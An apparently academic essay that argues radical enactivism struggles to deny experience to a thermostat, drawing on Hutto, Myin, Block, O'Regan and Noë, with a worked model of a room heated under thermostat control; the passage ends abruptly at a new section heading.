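# Does a Thermostat Have Experience? A Problem for Radical Enactivism

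## What radical enactivism says about experience

Radical enactivism is a position in the philosophy of mind that Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have developed since 2005. It concerns the simplest kinds of perceiving, feeling and acting, which need no language. On the usual view in cognitive science, an animal perceives by forming an inner model of its surroundings and uses that model to guide its actions. Hutto and Myin think basic minds do without such models. In their view, basic experience consists in what a creature does in its surroundings, and nothing inside the creature has to represent anything outside it.

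A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, switching the heating on or off as the temperature of a room changes, and it has no real inner model. If basic experience is nothing more than responsive activity, it is hard to see why a thermostat would lack it. How serious this problem is depends on exactly what radical enactivists have claimed, and they are more cautious in some places than in others.

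### What it is like

"Experience" here means what philosophers since Thomas Nagel have called "what it is like". In Nagel's example, which Rousseau-Lesage (2018) retells in *Le mouvement énactif et le problème difficile de la conscience*, a scientist could in principle describe every mechanism by which a bat navigates by echolocation and still leave out what it is like to be the bat. A state or activity is an experience if there is something it is like to undergo it, and a system is an experiencer if there is something it is like to be that system.

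On this definition, an experiencer need not think, have any notion of itself or be able to report anything, and its experience might be dim and monotonous. So the question is whether there is anything at all that it is like to be a thermostat, not whether a thermostat has a mind like a human one.

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why functions such as controlling behaviour or accessing one's own states come with experience. He called the problems of explaining the functions themselves "easy", because cognitive science has the tools for them. We can at least conceive of a robot that carries out every function of a human brain but has no experience. Rousseau-Lesage notes that the first enactivists hoped to close this gap between function and experience by giving up the orthodox picture of the mind.

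### The orthodox picture and three ways of rejecting it

On that picture, the mind contains representations, inner states that stand for things outside, and works on them by rules, much as a computer does. When we look at a tomato, light reaches our eyes only from its near side, yet we see a solid object with a back. The orthodox explanation is that the brain supplies the rest with an inner image or representation. Enactivists instead explain what we see by the perceiver's bodily activity over time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Enactivism*, they agree on this much but divide into three strands.

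Autopoietic enactivism, the oldest form, goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They start from the fact that living things produce and maintain themselves, which is what "autopoiesis" means. In staying alive, an organism "brings forth" a world that matters to it. Sucrose, for example, is a chemical anywhere, but it is food only where there is a bacterium that can live on it. The label "autopoietic" has come into use, although Thompson (2018) rejects it in a review of Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism*, because autopoiesis strictly applies only to single cells and his own central concept is autonomy, which is broader.

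J. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë introduced sensorimotor enactivism in a 2001 paper. Its central concept is the sensorimotor dependency (they write "contingency"), the way a system's sensory input changes when the system moves or acts. On this view, feeling a sponge's softness means having a practical grasp of how it would yield if pressed. We see a tomato as solid because we grasp how its look would change as we moved around it. Comparing the two older strands of enactivism, Thompson (2025) says in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* that he, Varela and Rosch spoke of enacting a world, while Noë speaks of enacting presence, the way things show up for a perceiver.

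Radical enactivism began as a criticism of the sensorimotor strand and has developed mostly by dropping claims that other enactivists make. Hutto and Myin try to find the smallest set of enactivist claims that is both defensible and worth defending. They drop the practical knowledge on which O'Regan and Noë relied, as well as the autopoietic idea that even simple organisms create meanings and respond to them. The thermostat is therefore a harder problem for radical enactivists than for other enactivists, who keep more claims they can use to deny that it has experience.

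Radical enactivism is different from the similarly named theory in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009) by the philosopher Anthony Chemero. Chemero also does without mental representations, but he builds on James Gibson's ecological psychology, which studies how animals respond to opportunities for action, and on the mathematics of dynamical systems. Hutto and Myin object to his talk of "picking up" information, which seems to them to reintroduce representations. Thompson replies that Chemero uses the phrase as Gibson did, without implying representations.

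### Hutto's complaint about knowledge

The word "radical" dates from *Knowing what?* (Hutto 2005), which contrasts radical enactivism with the "conservative" enactivism that Hutto found in O'Regan and Noë. O'Regan and Noë had described vision as exploration of the world "mediated by knowledge" of sensorimotor dependencies. They meant practical knowledge, such as knowing how to tie a shoelace. Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in 1949. He warned that if skilled action always rested on known rules, applying those rules would require further rules, and so on without end.

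Hutto argues that O'Regan and Noë repeatedly crossed the line Ryle drew. They wrote of the brain judging whether an object is stationary, or concluding that it must be hallucinating. They also wrote that seeing an object as stationary consists in knowing that it would shift one way on the retina if the eyes moved left and the other way if they moved right. Very few people know this. Changing "knowing that" to "knowing how" does not help, because nobody has learned how to move their eyes to produce a certain shift on the retina. Hutto thinks seeing is more like breathing than tying laces. We do not learn it by training, we cannot show someone else how to do it, and lungs do not fail for lack of knowledge.

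He also poses a dilemma about how much mastery of the dependencies experience requires. If it required full mastery, experience would be much rarer than it is, since a person whose expectations turn out wrong is surprised but does not stop seeing. If any degree of mastery, however poor, brings some experience, then mastery explains nothing.

O'Regan and Noë wrote that even a broken missile guidance system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery" of its sensorimotor dependencies. Hutto asks why one should call it ineffectual, since the faulty system still responds to its input in some regular way and one could equally credit it with perfect mastery of a different set of dependencies. Only someone who knows what the missile is for can call the system broken. The designer's purpose sets the standard for artefacts, and for living things Hutto turns to biological function, which is what a trait was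 selected to do.

Nobody in the exchange concludes that the missile has experiences. O'Regan and Noë held that mastery alone is not enough, because the perceiver must also attend to what the mastery makes available. But they described this attention as a kind of knowledge too, and Hutto removes the knowledge from both mastery and attention. A radical enactivist can therefore say less than they could about why the missile doesn't see.

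After these cuts, Hutto's thesis is only that seeing is a form of activity by which one explores the world. He deletes even the adjective "skilful", so the phrase "skilled engagement", often used to summarise radical enactivism, needs some care. It can mean activity shaped by a history of earlier encounters, but not activity that draws on a store of know-how. Hutto concedes that his pruned thesis is hardly a theory at all. He presents it as a reminder of what we ordinarily mean by seeing, which is useful for preventing certain confusions but does not provide a way to determine which unfamiliar systems can see.

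### Information is not content

The 2005 paper was about knowledge. In their two books, Hutto and Myin extended the attack to every kind of content. Their argument depends on a distinction between two things that people loosely call information.

Information as covariance is the reliable variation of one state with another. The number of rings in a trunk varies with the age of the tree, so the rings carry information about its age. A state has content when it can be correct or incorrect about something. *Extensive enactivism* (Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin, 2014) takes this definition from the philosopher Tim Crane, for whom a state with content has a condition under which it represents the world correctly. A botanist who counts the rings may wrongly believe that the tree is eighty years old. The rings themselves can't be incorrect, and if an unusual summer produces an extra one, that only slightly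 weakens the correlation between rings and years.

In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) raise what they call the hard problem of content, which is to explain, in terms natural science can accept, how a basic mind comes to have content. One could start from covariance, which is scientifically respectable but contains nothing correct or incorrect. One could instead start from a richer notion of information that has content built in, but would then have to explain where in nature that content comes from. Hutto and Myin think nobody has explained this.

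The best-known attempt appeals to biological function. Something in a frog's visual system has the function of getting the frog to snap at flies, and it can fail to do so. Hutto and Myin accept that this gives a standard of success and failure but argue, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that it does not give a description under which the frog represents its prey. Natural selection favors frogs that eat flies, whether they represent the flies as flies or as small dark moving dots. According to Thompson, Hutto and Myin conclude in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) that the frog targets the fly without representing it as anything. They call this directedness without content "ur-intentionality".

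Hutto and Myin's result covers all of basic cognition, by which they mean every cognitive activity that does not involve public language or cultural symbols. This includes much of what adult humans do. Roberts (2013), reviewing *Radicalizing Enactivism*, similarly writes that only the most linguistically sophisticated processes keep their representational content. On this view, content enters the world late, with social practices of making claims. Before that, organisms are sensitive to covariant information and act accordingly, but they do not take in and process messages. Hutto and Myin also deny that perceptual experience has representational content.

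The argument faces two objections. It rests largely on the failure of existing theories of content, but the encyclopedia entry lists several philosophers, including Miłkowski, Buckner and Piccinini, who think the problem can be solved, or at least answered in principle or avoided. Thompson's objection bears more directly on experience. In the phenomenological tradition, the content of a perception includes how the thing appears to the perceiver, which need not involve any inner representation. Denying content in that sense would leave very little for "what it is like" to refer to. Hutto and Myin use "content" only for correctness conditions, so their claim, read charitably, is narrower. The tomato still looks some way to the perceiver, but its looking that way is not a claim that could be true or false.

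Even if the argument succeeds, it provides only part of a theory of experience. A stone has no content either, so Hutto and Myin still have to say what experience is.

### Experience as activity

Myin and Hutto give their most direct answer in *Enacting is Enough*, a short commentary on a paper about colour by the philosopher Dave Ward. Ward explains a person's colour experience by her implicit knowledge that she can sort, track and tell apart coloured things. Myin and Hutto see two ways to read this. If the knowledge is a real inner state that brings about the experience, there is no evidence for it, and experience becomes an additional product that processes without experience somehow generate. If "knowledge" only means that she has these abilities, it describes her experience without explaining it. They prefer the second reading, but add that she must actually exercise the abilities. They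 write that "being experientially aware just is enacting", meaning that to be perceptually aware is to exercise perceptual abilities.

The activity Myin and Hutto have in mind involves brain, body and surroundings, not just outward behaviour, and it includes being acted upon. It doesn't require constant movement, but it does take time, so they hold that the whole experience can't be found inside the head at any one instant. They also hold that the experience is identical to the activity. They therefore think it is futile to look for a more basic process that gives rise to awareness, since they take awareness to be present in carrying out the activity.

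It is doubtful that an identity of this kind removes the hard problem, and Hutto had seen the difficulty in 2005. One can describe any activity in purely physical terms without mentioning what it is like, so there will always be a question about how that description relates to a description of the experience. In *The enactive approach* (2021), Noë goes further and accuses Hutto and Myin of reductionism and eliminativism. The reply, *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, rejects his charge that radical enactivism denies experience. The thermostat would be no problem for an eliminativist, who thinks that nothing has experience, but radical enactivists do not take that position.

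### Three commitments

One can measure how radical the position is by three commitments:

- There is no content in basic minds.
- Experience is activity, not an inner product.
- Explaining experience requires no extra ingredient.

Hutto and Myin do not present these as a set. The grouping is a way to judge how much of their theory a given reply to the thermostat argument preserves, and some of its parts have stronger textual support than others.

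The denial of content has the firmest support. Both books were written to defend it, and Hutto and Myin explicitly apply it to phenomenal experience as well as intentionality. The claim that experience is activity rests above all on *Enacting is Enough*, where Myin and Hutto deny that experiences are inner events and identify them with organisms' interactions with the world. The two commitments are independent. Someone who believed in raw inner sensations that represent nothing could accept the first and reject the second. The sensorimotor theorists come close to the opposite combination, since they treat experience as something we do but, on Hutto's reading, still hold that it depends on knowledge with content.

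Support for the third commitment is more scattered. Radical enactivists share it with O'Regan and Noë, who also denied that experience is something over and above the perceiver's interaction with the world. Myin and Hutto end their commentary by claiming that enaction is enough for perceptual awareness in general. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* they say that the best way to understand most of what humans do and experience is by appeal to "nothing more than" embodied interactions with the surroundings. But Hutto also warned in 2005 against discarding sensations along with the false picture of them as inner objects. He suggested that an echolocation device for blind people does not give them visual experience because it does not produce visual sensations. He regards sensations as an integral part of acting and being acted upon, but a critic could fairly ask whether they are still something over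 and above the interaction.

### Some activity, or any activity?

The claim that experience is activity of some kind does not imply that any activity guided by information is experience, just as every waltz being a dance does not imply that every dance is a waltz. The two claims are easy to confuse, but the thermostat has experience only if something like the second is true.

Hutto and Myin assert the first claim, but several passages are evidence against attributing the second to them. According to the encyclopedia entry, radical enactivists allow that a creature's cognition can be directed at the world even when there is nothing it is like to engage in it. In a note to the 2005 paper, Hutto calls it ridiculous to suppose that experience occurs wherever there is a potential for action, because at any moment we are able to do a great many things but don't have the corresponding experiences.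 Myin and Hutto refer to "certain, perhaps complex" activities of perceiving, and they write about organisms throughout. Even the founders of the autopoietic strand, who found significance and a sort of interpretation in the simplest living things, said that this was very different from interpretation that depends on experience.

If being aware just is enacting, then whatever enacts is aware, so whether a thermostat is aware depends on what counts as enacting. The word "organism" excludes the thermostat by stipulation, without giving a reason. "Exercising perceptual abilities" helps only if one can say, without mentioning experience, why a device that responds differently to warm and cold lacks such an ability. *Not-Quite-So Radical Enactivism* (2016), a commentary on a paper by Kirchhoff and Hutto, raises the same difficulty about human beings. People interact with their surroundings in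 far more ways than they are aware of, so something has to distinguish the interactions that make up consciousness, and the commentary suggests that representation seems to be needed for this. Radical enactivists cannot accept that suggestion, so they would have to base any distinction on the activity itself or on the kind of system that engages in it.

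## The argument that a thermostat is an experiencer

Considering a particular thermostat makes it easier to judge how much thermostats have in common with basic minds as radical enactivists describe them.

### A thermostat at work

Imagine a room on a winter day when the temperature outside stays at 5 °C. The room loses heat through its walls, faster the warmer it is, and an electric heater warms it whenever a thermostat closes a switch. A simple model of the room is

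dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + hu

where T is the temperature of the room and T_out the temperature outside. The constant k is 0.1 per hour and fixes how fast heat leaks away. The heater is on when u = 1 and off when u = 0, and h, which is 3 °C per hour, is how fast it would warm a room that lost no heat. The thermostat turns the heater on when T falls to 19.5 °C and off when T rises to 20.5 °C.

When the heater goes off, the room is 15.5 degrees warmer than the air outside, and this difference shrinks at a rate of one tenth of its current size per hour. After 10 ln(15.5/14.5) hours, or about 40 minutes, the difference is down to 14.5 degrees, the room is at 19.5 °C, and the heater comes on. If the heater ran forever, the room would settle at 35 °C, where the leak cancels the heating. The gap between the room and 35 °C also shrinks from 15.5 degrees to 14.5, so the warming takes another 40 minutes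 and the whole cycle lasts about 80 minutes.

The switch covaries with the temperature: it is on when the room is colder than 19.5 °C and off when the room is warmer than 20.5 °C. Its position therefore carries information about the room in the same sense that tree rings carry information about a tree's age. The covariance is coarse, because during the ordinary cycle, when the temperature stays inside the one-degree band, the heater is on between 48 and 52 per cent of the time at any given temperature. An observer who saw only the switch could tell whether the room was warming or cooling, but would learn hardly anything about how warm it was.

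Over longer periods, the switching also varies with the weather. If it is 0 °C outside, each warming phase lasts about 60 minutes and each cooling phase about 30, so the heater runs two thirds of the time instead of half. The thermostat does this without an outdoor sensor, so reliable variation with distant things is easy to achieve.

The thermostat's actions also change what it senses next. At 20 °C, the room warms by 1.5 °C per hour with the heater on and cools by 1.5 °C per hour with it off. At any temperature, turning the heater on adds 3 °C per hour to the rate at which the sensor's reading changes. This is a very simple sensorimotor dependency.

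Finally, the thermostat has a memory. At 20 °C, the heater is on if the room has warmed up from 19.5 °C and off if it has cooled down from 20.5 °C. To predict what the heater will do, one therefore has to know something about the past temperature as well as the present one. The position of the switch stores that information, and since the switch has two positions, the memory is one bit. Engineers include the gap between the thresholds because with a single threshold the heater would flicker on and off.

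A thermostat is therefore a minimal action-guiding system, a simple system in which a state that varies with the surroundings controls what the system does. Control requires more than covariance. If someone cuts the wire between the switch and the heater, the switch still varies with the temperature but no longer controls the heater.

### The four steps

If basic experience is responsive activity and requires no inner representation, someone might argue like this:

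1. Whatever uses information to form its actions is an experiencer.
2. A thermostat uses information.
3. Switching the heater is an action, which the thermostat forms from that information.
4. So a thermostat is an experiencer.

This argument is a reconstruction from what radical enactivists and their critics have written, and nobody seems to have published it in exactly these steps. It is meant as an objection to radical enactivism, since most people are sure that the conclusion is false. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a radical enactivist who wants to avoid it has to reject at least one of them. The general claim in step 1 is the only premise they can reject without changing the meaning of a word.

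### Does a thermostat use information?

Neither a thermostat nor, in the radical enactivists' view, a brain engaged in basic perception uses information by receiving a message, reading it and deciding what to do about it. In a post about their second book, Hutto and Myin warn against thinking of information as a commodity that a brain could pick up, store or manipulate. They borrow a comparison from Timpson, who wrote about quantum teleportation that one should not picture the transmission of information as the transport of potatoes or the piping of water. On their account, neural activity in the good cases maintains a connection with some feature of the world and so influences how the organism responds. The same description fits a thermostat, whose switch maintains a connection with the temperature and so influences how the device responds.

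Hutto and Myin also can't object that the switch doesn't know what temperature is. The same post discusses Cao's comparison of a single neuron with the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the questions. On Cao's account, the neuron turns inputs into outputs without knowing anything about what they mean. Hutto and Myin accept this and extend it to all neural activity. They could answer that organisms perceive and neurons don't, and Cao does say that whole organisms have a flexibility their parts lack. But then the thermostat would be excluded because it lacks flexibility, not because it lacks information.

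Some of their allies make the required notion of use weaker still. After *Radicalizing Enactivism*, followers of Gibson's ecological psychology wondered whether they could still talk about information at all. *Information without content* (2015) argues that they can, provided that information is "for" something and not "about" something. Information in this sense is for affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer, and it exists only in use. A falling temperature need not be about anything to be information of this kind. Insisting that only animals have affordances would exclude the thermostat by definition.

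Radical enactivists can't deny that a thermostat uses information on the grounds that it contains no model of its surroundings, because they hold that basic minds contain no such models either. A looser sense of "model" also doesn't separate thermostats from organisms. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) argues that anything that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment, but in a sense closer to dynamical systems theory than to computing. The model arises from the system's behaviour over time, and we don't have to postulate it to explain that behaviour. The paper's notion of regulation covers both a thermostat controlling a room's temperature and an organism controlling its own.

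"Use" can be defined so weakly that everything qualifies. Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar write in *Perceptual presence enacted* that organisms respond to the statistical structure of their environment without describing it internally, much as the solar system "acts out" Newton's laws without representing them. The comparison illustrates their point about representation well. But a planet's motion also varies reliably with the positions of other bodies, and hardly anyone would say that the planet uses information. A thermostat differs because it has a part that varies with the surroundings and controls something else, and the connection between them can be cut. A planet has no such part. So the thermostat uses information in a sense that excludes planets. Radical enactivists have to accept the premise on this reading, because it is hard to see what more they could say about a simple animal without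 bringing back content or adding some further condition.

### Is switching a heater an action?

Philosophers often reserve "action" for what an agent does intentionally, and an intention appears to represent what is intended. By that standard a thermostat doesn't act, but neither does a creature whose mind has no content, so a radical enactivist can't use the standard. Hutto's comparison of seeing with breathing also counts against requiring skill or deliberation.

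Writers on control and cybernetics apply the word "observer" broadly. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) describes the thermostat as a minimal observer because it senses the temperature, compares it with a set point and acts by toggling the heater. "Observer" here is a technical term for anything with this structure, so calling a thermostat an observer leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be one.

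A critic may reasonably wonder whether radical enactivism can be stricter. Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, points out that two wrestlers also interact dynamically, and asks whether wrestling is therefore a case of mentality. He traces the question to Aristotle, who asked how perceiving something differs from merely undergoing its effects, as when the sun warms one's hair. Matthen suspects that Hutto and Myin are not much troubled by this, but they should be, at least where experience is concerned. The room warms a thermostat's sensor as the sun warms hair, but the thermostat then changes the room, which affects the sensor in turn, so in this respect the thermostat is more like a wrestler.

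There are two natural objections to the claim that the thermostat acts. The first is that a manufacturer or householder chose its thresholds, so it carries out someone else's purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar contrast among enactivists, who think minds work quite differently from mechanisms driven entirely by externally sourced programs. The second is that the thermostat regulates a room and not itself, so nothing is at stake for it. Either may turn out to be what matters for experience, but the first concerns where the standard for the activity comes from, and the second concerns whom the activity serves. Neither shows that the thermostat does nothing. If "action" means only that a system changes its surroundings under the control of its own states, switching the heater is an action, and radical enactivists have given no more demanding account of action that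 a basic mind must satisfy.

### Is every such system an experiencer?

That leaves the general claim that whatever uses information to form its actions is an experiencer. Hutto and Myin sometimes come close to this claim. As Matthen quotes them, they hold that basic cognition is constituted by concrete patterns of activity in an environment, "nothing more or less", and they equate ways of experiencing with ways of responding. Early in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they write that mentality consists in interaction "with the possible exception of phenomenality", their word for what experience is like. By the end of the book, they drop the exception and propose to take phenomenality as "nothing but forms of activities".

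Michael Kirchhoff and Hutto later defended the identity in *Never Mind the Gap* (2016). They discuss neurophenomenology, a research programme that studies experience by combining brain science with careful first-person description. To deal with the hard problem, they argue, it must give up its opposition to reduction and accept a strict identity between consciousness and an organism's activity.

The identity alone doesn't settle which activities are experiences. The encyclopedia entry says that things show up in experience only where there are "organismic activities of certain kinds", which gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. Neither the identity nor this condition commits a radical enactivist to the general premise or gives them a reason to reject it.

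*Crossing the Explanatory Gap by Legwork, not by Fiat* (2016) agrees with *Never Mind the Gap* that consciousness and embodied action are one and the same, but disputes its claim that we must simply posit this identity and cannot fully explain it. If we knew why a certain activity is an experience, we could presumably work out which other activities are experiences too. Merely positing the identity doesn't tell us this, so we could extend it to thermostats or refuse to without contradicting anything else in the theory.

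A radical enactivist, then, need not accept step 1 as it stands, but does need to put something in its place.

### Why better definitions don't avoid the problem

It might seem that we could avoid the conclusion and keep the general claim by improving the definitions. Perhaps a system uses information only if it can learn, or acts only if it is alive. The thermostat would then fail step 2 or step 3.

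Saying that the thermostat lacks "real use" does not save the general premise. Let "thin use" be the kind of use that the thermostat exhibits, and let C be whatever condition someone wants to build into "real use". The claim that everything with real use is an experiencer is then the same as the claim that everything with thin use *that also satisfies C* is an experiencer, so the theorist has still added C to the premise. The same holds for "action" and "information". If we required information to have content, radical enactivists could not even apply the premise to basic minds, since they think that basic minds have no content.

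So whichever word one strengthens, the change limits which information-using systems are experiencers. An architectural constraint is a requirement on how a system is organised, made or maintained, beyond the requirement that it use information to act. A definition can honestly include such a constraint. But once the constraint is explicit, one can ask why experience should depend on it, and whether a theory presented as invoking "nothing more than" embodied interaction is entitled to it.

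### Block's laptop and the nearly blind patient

In *Behaviorism revisited*, the philosopher Ned Block (2001) makes an argument against sensorimotor enactivism that closely resembles the thermostat argument. He maintains that a major strand of the view, as O'Regan and Noë (2001) develop it in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, is a form of behaviourism and has some of behaviourism's usual defects.

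Block takes O'Regan and Noë to hold that the qualitative character of an experience consists in the sensorimotor dependencies at play in perceiving. These dependencies are relations between inputs and outputs, limited to those that essentially involve a perceptual system. It would follow that any two systems that share these relations have the same experience, and that any two systems with the same experience share these relations. Block argues only against the first consequence.

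Block's counterexample combines two medical conditions. Some people have such severe damage to their visual system that they can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark, roughly as if each eye were covered by half a ping-pong ball. Others are so paralysed that they control only a few movements, such as blinking. If a patient had both conditions, their visual input would depend on movement in so few ways that one could apparently list them all and program them into an ordinary laptop. If experience consists in those dependencies, then the laptop has visual experiences like the patient's. Block thinks there can be no doubt that the patient has some visual experience and the laptop has none.

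Block also rejects the reply that paralysis makes experience so faint that a laptop could plausibly have it. People who have been completely paralysed for a time often report that their experience was normal throughout. And he judges that the ping-pong balls leave experience just as vivid as before, but with much less information in it.

The example rests on Block's more general objection that experience depends on what happens between input and output. He thinks the same responses could result from experience in one system and from a simple computation without experience in another. Two computers can differ in a similar way. Both solve the same arithmetic problems in decimal notation, but one calculates in decimal, while the other converts the problem into binary, calculates, and converts the answer back. If a programmer adds delays so that both take equally long, they are indistinguishable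 from the outside.

O'Regan and Noë reply in the same issue that their view does not imply what Block says it does. They argue that programming the dependencies into the laptop does not give it *knowledge* of them, meaning practical mastery, and they find it difficult to see how a machine without a body could have that. They add that the patient has other senses and feels the heat of a glowing object as it comes closer, so the limited visual input is correlated with input of other kinds. They also say that the laptop lacks any capacity for thought or perceptual attention. They think it would probably be perceptually conscious if someone gave it understanding and a body that worked to some degree like ours.

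The point about the body is weaker than it looks. If we connect the laptop to a light sensor with a motorised shutter, its input goes dark when it closes the shutter, as the patient's does when they blink. The laptop then has a small body, or at least as much of one as the patient can still move. The point about the other senses corrects Block's description of the patient, but an engineer can easily add a heat sensor to the laptop, and we can imagine a patient who has lost the feeling in their skin. So the reply depends on mastery, thought and attention.

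O'Regan and Noë draw on similar ideas in replying to Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, whose commentary describes a robot that plays ping-pong. The robot uses visual input, learns its own sensorimotor dependencies and exploits them for simple goals, such as winning by not too many points. Clark and Toribio find it implausible that the robot has even modest visual experience. O'Regan and Noë agree, saying that the robot is far too simple. In their view, it lacks the background of intentions, concepts and language against which talk of experience makes sense, and its mastery of sensorimotor dependencies is slight compared with an animal's.

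They also introduce two properties that are supposed to explain why perceiving has a sensory feel when merely thinking does not. Bodiliness is the dependence of sensory input on the perceiver's own movements. Grabbiness is the tendency of sudden changes to seize attention, as when a mouse shifts a book on the table and one's eyes flick towards it. Radical enactivists can take over both, and Myin and colleagues explain them without mentioning representation, saying that the organism's own movements and changes in the environment systematically alter how the environment affects the organism. On this abstract description, the thermostat has crude versions of both. The heater alters the sensor's reading, and an open window soon trips the switch, though the thermostat plainly has no attention for the change to seize.

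### What is left of the reply without knowledge

A radical enactivist cannot simply repeat O'Regan and Noë's answer to Block, because its first part depends on the practical knowledge that Hutto removes. Hutto himself notes that this knowledge sits between input and output and enables a system to respond as it does, which is why O'Regan and Noë are not treating experience as a mere disposition to respond. Without it, the charge of behaviourism becomes harder to answer. Eric Thomson raised this worry in a comment on Hutto and Myin's post, asking how they saw themselves as different from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner.

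Radical enactivists do have an answer, because the activity they identify with experience includes brain activity. Block's patient and laptop may give the same visible responses and still be doing very different things, if "doing" covers the activity of billions of neurons as well as a blink. So a radical enactivist can agree with Block that input-output relations are not enough.

But radical enactivists then have to say which internal differences matter. Block can say that the patient's brain contains a state with the right computational or biological character. Those who explain perception by representation can point to a difference in what the two systems represent. Radical enactivists have to find the difference in the patient's organisation, history or abilities, and describe it without mentioning content or experience. They also need a constraint for the laptop.

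The thermostat is in one respect a harder case for enactivists than Block's laptop. The laptop need only reproduce a table of inputs and outputs, so an enactivist can fairly object that it isn't engaged with anything. The thermostat continuously interacts with a real room, and each of its actions helps determine what it senses next. In another respect the thermostat is an easier case, because it isn't designed to match anyone. Block chose the laptop to match a person who has experience, so a sensorimotor theorist who denies that the laptop has experience is under pressure to say what the person has in addition. The thermostat differs from any perceiver in countless ways, but having so many differences to choose from makes it more important to explain why a given one should count.

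### What representation used to exclude

Those who accept inner representations have a familiar way to deny that simple devices have experience. They can argue that experience requires a state that represents the world in the right way, and that a thermostat has no such state. Radical enactivists deny that basic minds represent the world, so for these minds they can't use this argument or rely on a theory of representation to determine which systems have experience.

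In his review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Roberts describes the usual teleofunctional account, on which two factors determine what a state represents. One is the information that a signal carries and that the state covaries with. The other is the proper function of the "consumer", the part of the system that responds to the state. A state of a creature's visual system represents a feature because its consumer has the function of responding to signals that indicate that feature. If covariance were enough, tree rings would count as representations. On this account they don't, because no part of the tree has the function of responding to them.

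It is less obvious that requiring a consumer excludes the thermostat. The heater responds to the switch, which is what its designer put it there to do. A theorist who counts only biological functions will say that the thermostat represents nothing. A theorist who also counts functions given by a designer may conclude that it represents the temperature, and will then need a further condition for experience to deny that the thermostat has any.

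Matthen offers a stricter test. He agrees with Hutto and Myin that covariance is not content, but thinks that a state which carries information has content if the system treats it according to the logic of that information. For example, someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, tends to come to believe that q. Similarly, in vision, cells that respond to circles, horizontal lines and an oval feed into another area, which becomes active only when these shapes are arranged as a face. In both cases the system combines states in a way that suits the information they carry. A thermostat has one switch with two positions, and no other state that the switch could combine with, well or badly, so it has no content on Matthen's test.

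This would be enough to exclude the thermostat if experience required content. It would not show that everything with content has experience, and Matthen does not claim that it does. He finds content in a simple robot by Rodney Brooks that wanders about and avoids obstacles, so someone who thinks the robot feels nothing will need further conditions. Representationalists therefore have their own difficulties with simple machines, but they can start from a principled distinction between states that merely covary with something and states that represent it.

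Radical enactivists reject that distinction as a guide to basic minds. They can still appeal to biological function, which gives them a standard of success and failure that doesn't require content. But function alone is a poor guide to experience. Lungs have a function and respond to the state of the blood, with some help from the nervous system, yet hardly anyone believes they are experiencers.

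### What an adequate constraint must do

One can respond to this argument in three ways. The first is to accept the conclusion and allow that a thermostat has some extremely simple experience, a view David Chalmers has been willing to consider. The second is to refuse the question, arguing that talk of experience has no clear application to thermostats. The third is to reject the general premise and add a constraint.

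Anyone who chooses the constraint has to exclude the thermostat, a popular test case. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, uses the thermostat as its paradigm of something that isn't. The thermostat is credited with only two of the framework's 37 indicators of consciousness, responses that scale appropriately and a kind of self-stabilising regulation, and both are granted only out of charity. The resulting probability that it is conscious is 0.000. This result isn't independent evidence against the thermostat, because the paper uses it to check that the method gives sensible results, and a different result would have been a reason to revise the method.

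The other half of the test comes from Block's patient, who is nearly blind and nearly paralysed. A constraint that excludes the thermostat must not be so demanding that it excludes the patient too. This restricts enactivists, who tend to emphasise movement and exploration. If experience required a system to move around its surroundings, or to have a rich variety of current sensory input, neither the thermostat nor the patient would qualify.

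Ordinary sleepers pose a similar problem. O'Brien and Opie (2001), in *Sins of omission and commission*, object to O'Regan and Noë that dreams and hallucinations include visual experience even though the visual system is not interacting with the world at the time. Myin and colleagues answer that such experiences re-enact earlier perceptual ones without the external patterns that normally cause them. If that is right, it can also help with the patient, whose experience may depend on abilities acquired earlier. But the requirement then concerns a system's past, or the abilities it retains, rather than its current interaction with its surroundings.

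A constraint could pass both halves of the test and still explain nothing. "Being human", for example, excludes the thermostat and keeps the patient. Numerical thresholds are hardly better. A programmable thermostat that stores 336 temperatures, one for every half hour of the week, would meet a requirement of more than one bit of memory, but it is no more plausible as an experiencer than a basic thermostat.

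*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes that a system has experience only if its activity helps to rebuild the organisation that produces its later discriminations. A conventional thermostat fails this test because an equivalent unit could replace it without losing anything relevant to the control of the room. The replacement would need to inherit at most one bit, and starting with the wrong one would only make the room turn back towards the other threshold a little early. The paper applies its proposal unusually strictly. It declines to add a complexity threshold "solely to exclude simple adaptive systems", and accepts that any organism or controller that really met its conditions, however simple, would have a minimal form of experience. This is the right way to treat a constraint, whether or not one agrees with the proposal. Anyone who uses the constraint to deny that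 a thermostat has experience must also deny experience to every other system that fails it, and must accept the unfamiliar systems that meet it.

The test has better evidence for its verdict on the patient than for its verdict on the thermostat. People who have recovered from complete paralysis have told others what they experienced, and many people with very little sight can describe what they see. A thermostat can't report anything, so the verdict on it depends on a confident and widely shared judgement. Wrongly excluding the patient is therefore a much stronger reason to abandon a constraint than wrongly including the thermostat.

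## Accepting the conclusion, or rejecting the question

Accepting that a thermostat has experience is the reply that fits most easily with the rest of radical enactivism. It requires no content, no inner product and no extra ingredient, so it is consistent with all three radical commitments. The drawback is that hardly anyone believes the conclusion. But widely shared judgements can be wrong, and David Chalmers, who isn't an enactivist, has given reasons for taking it seriously.

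### From a network to a thermostat

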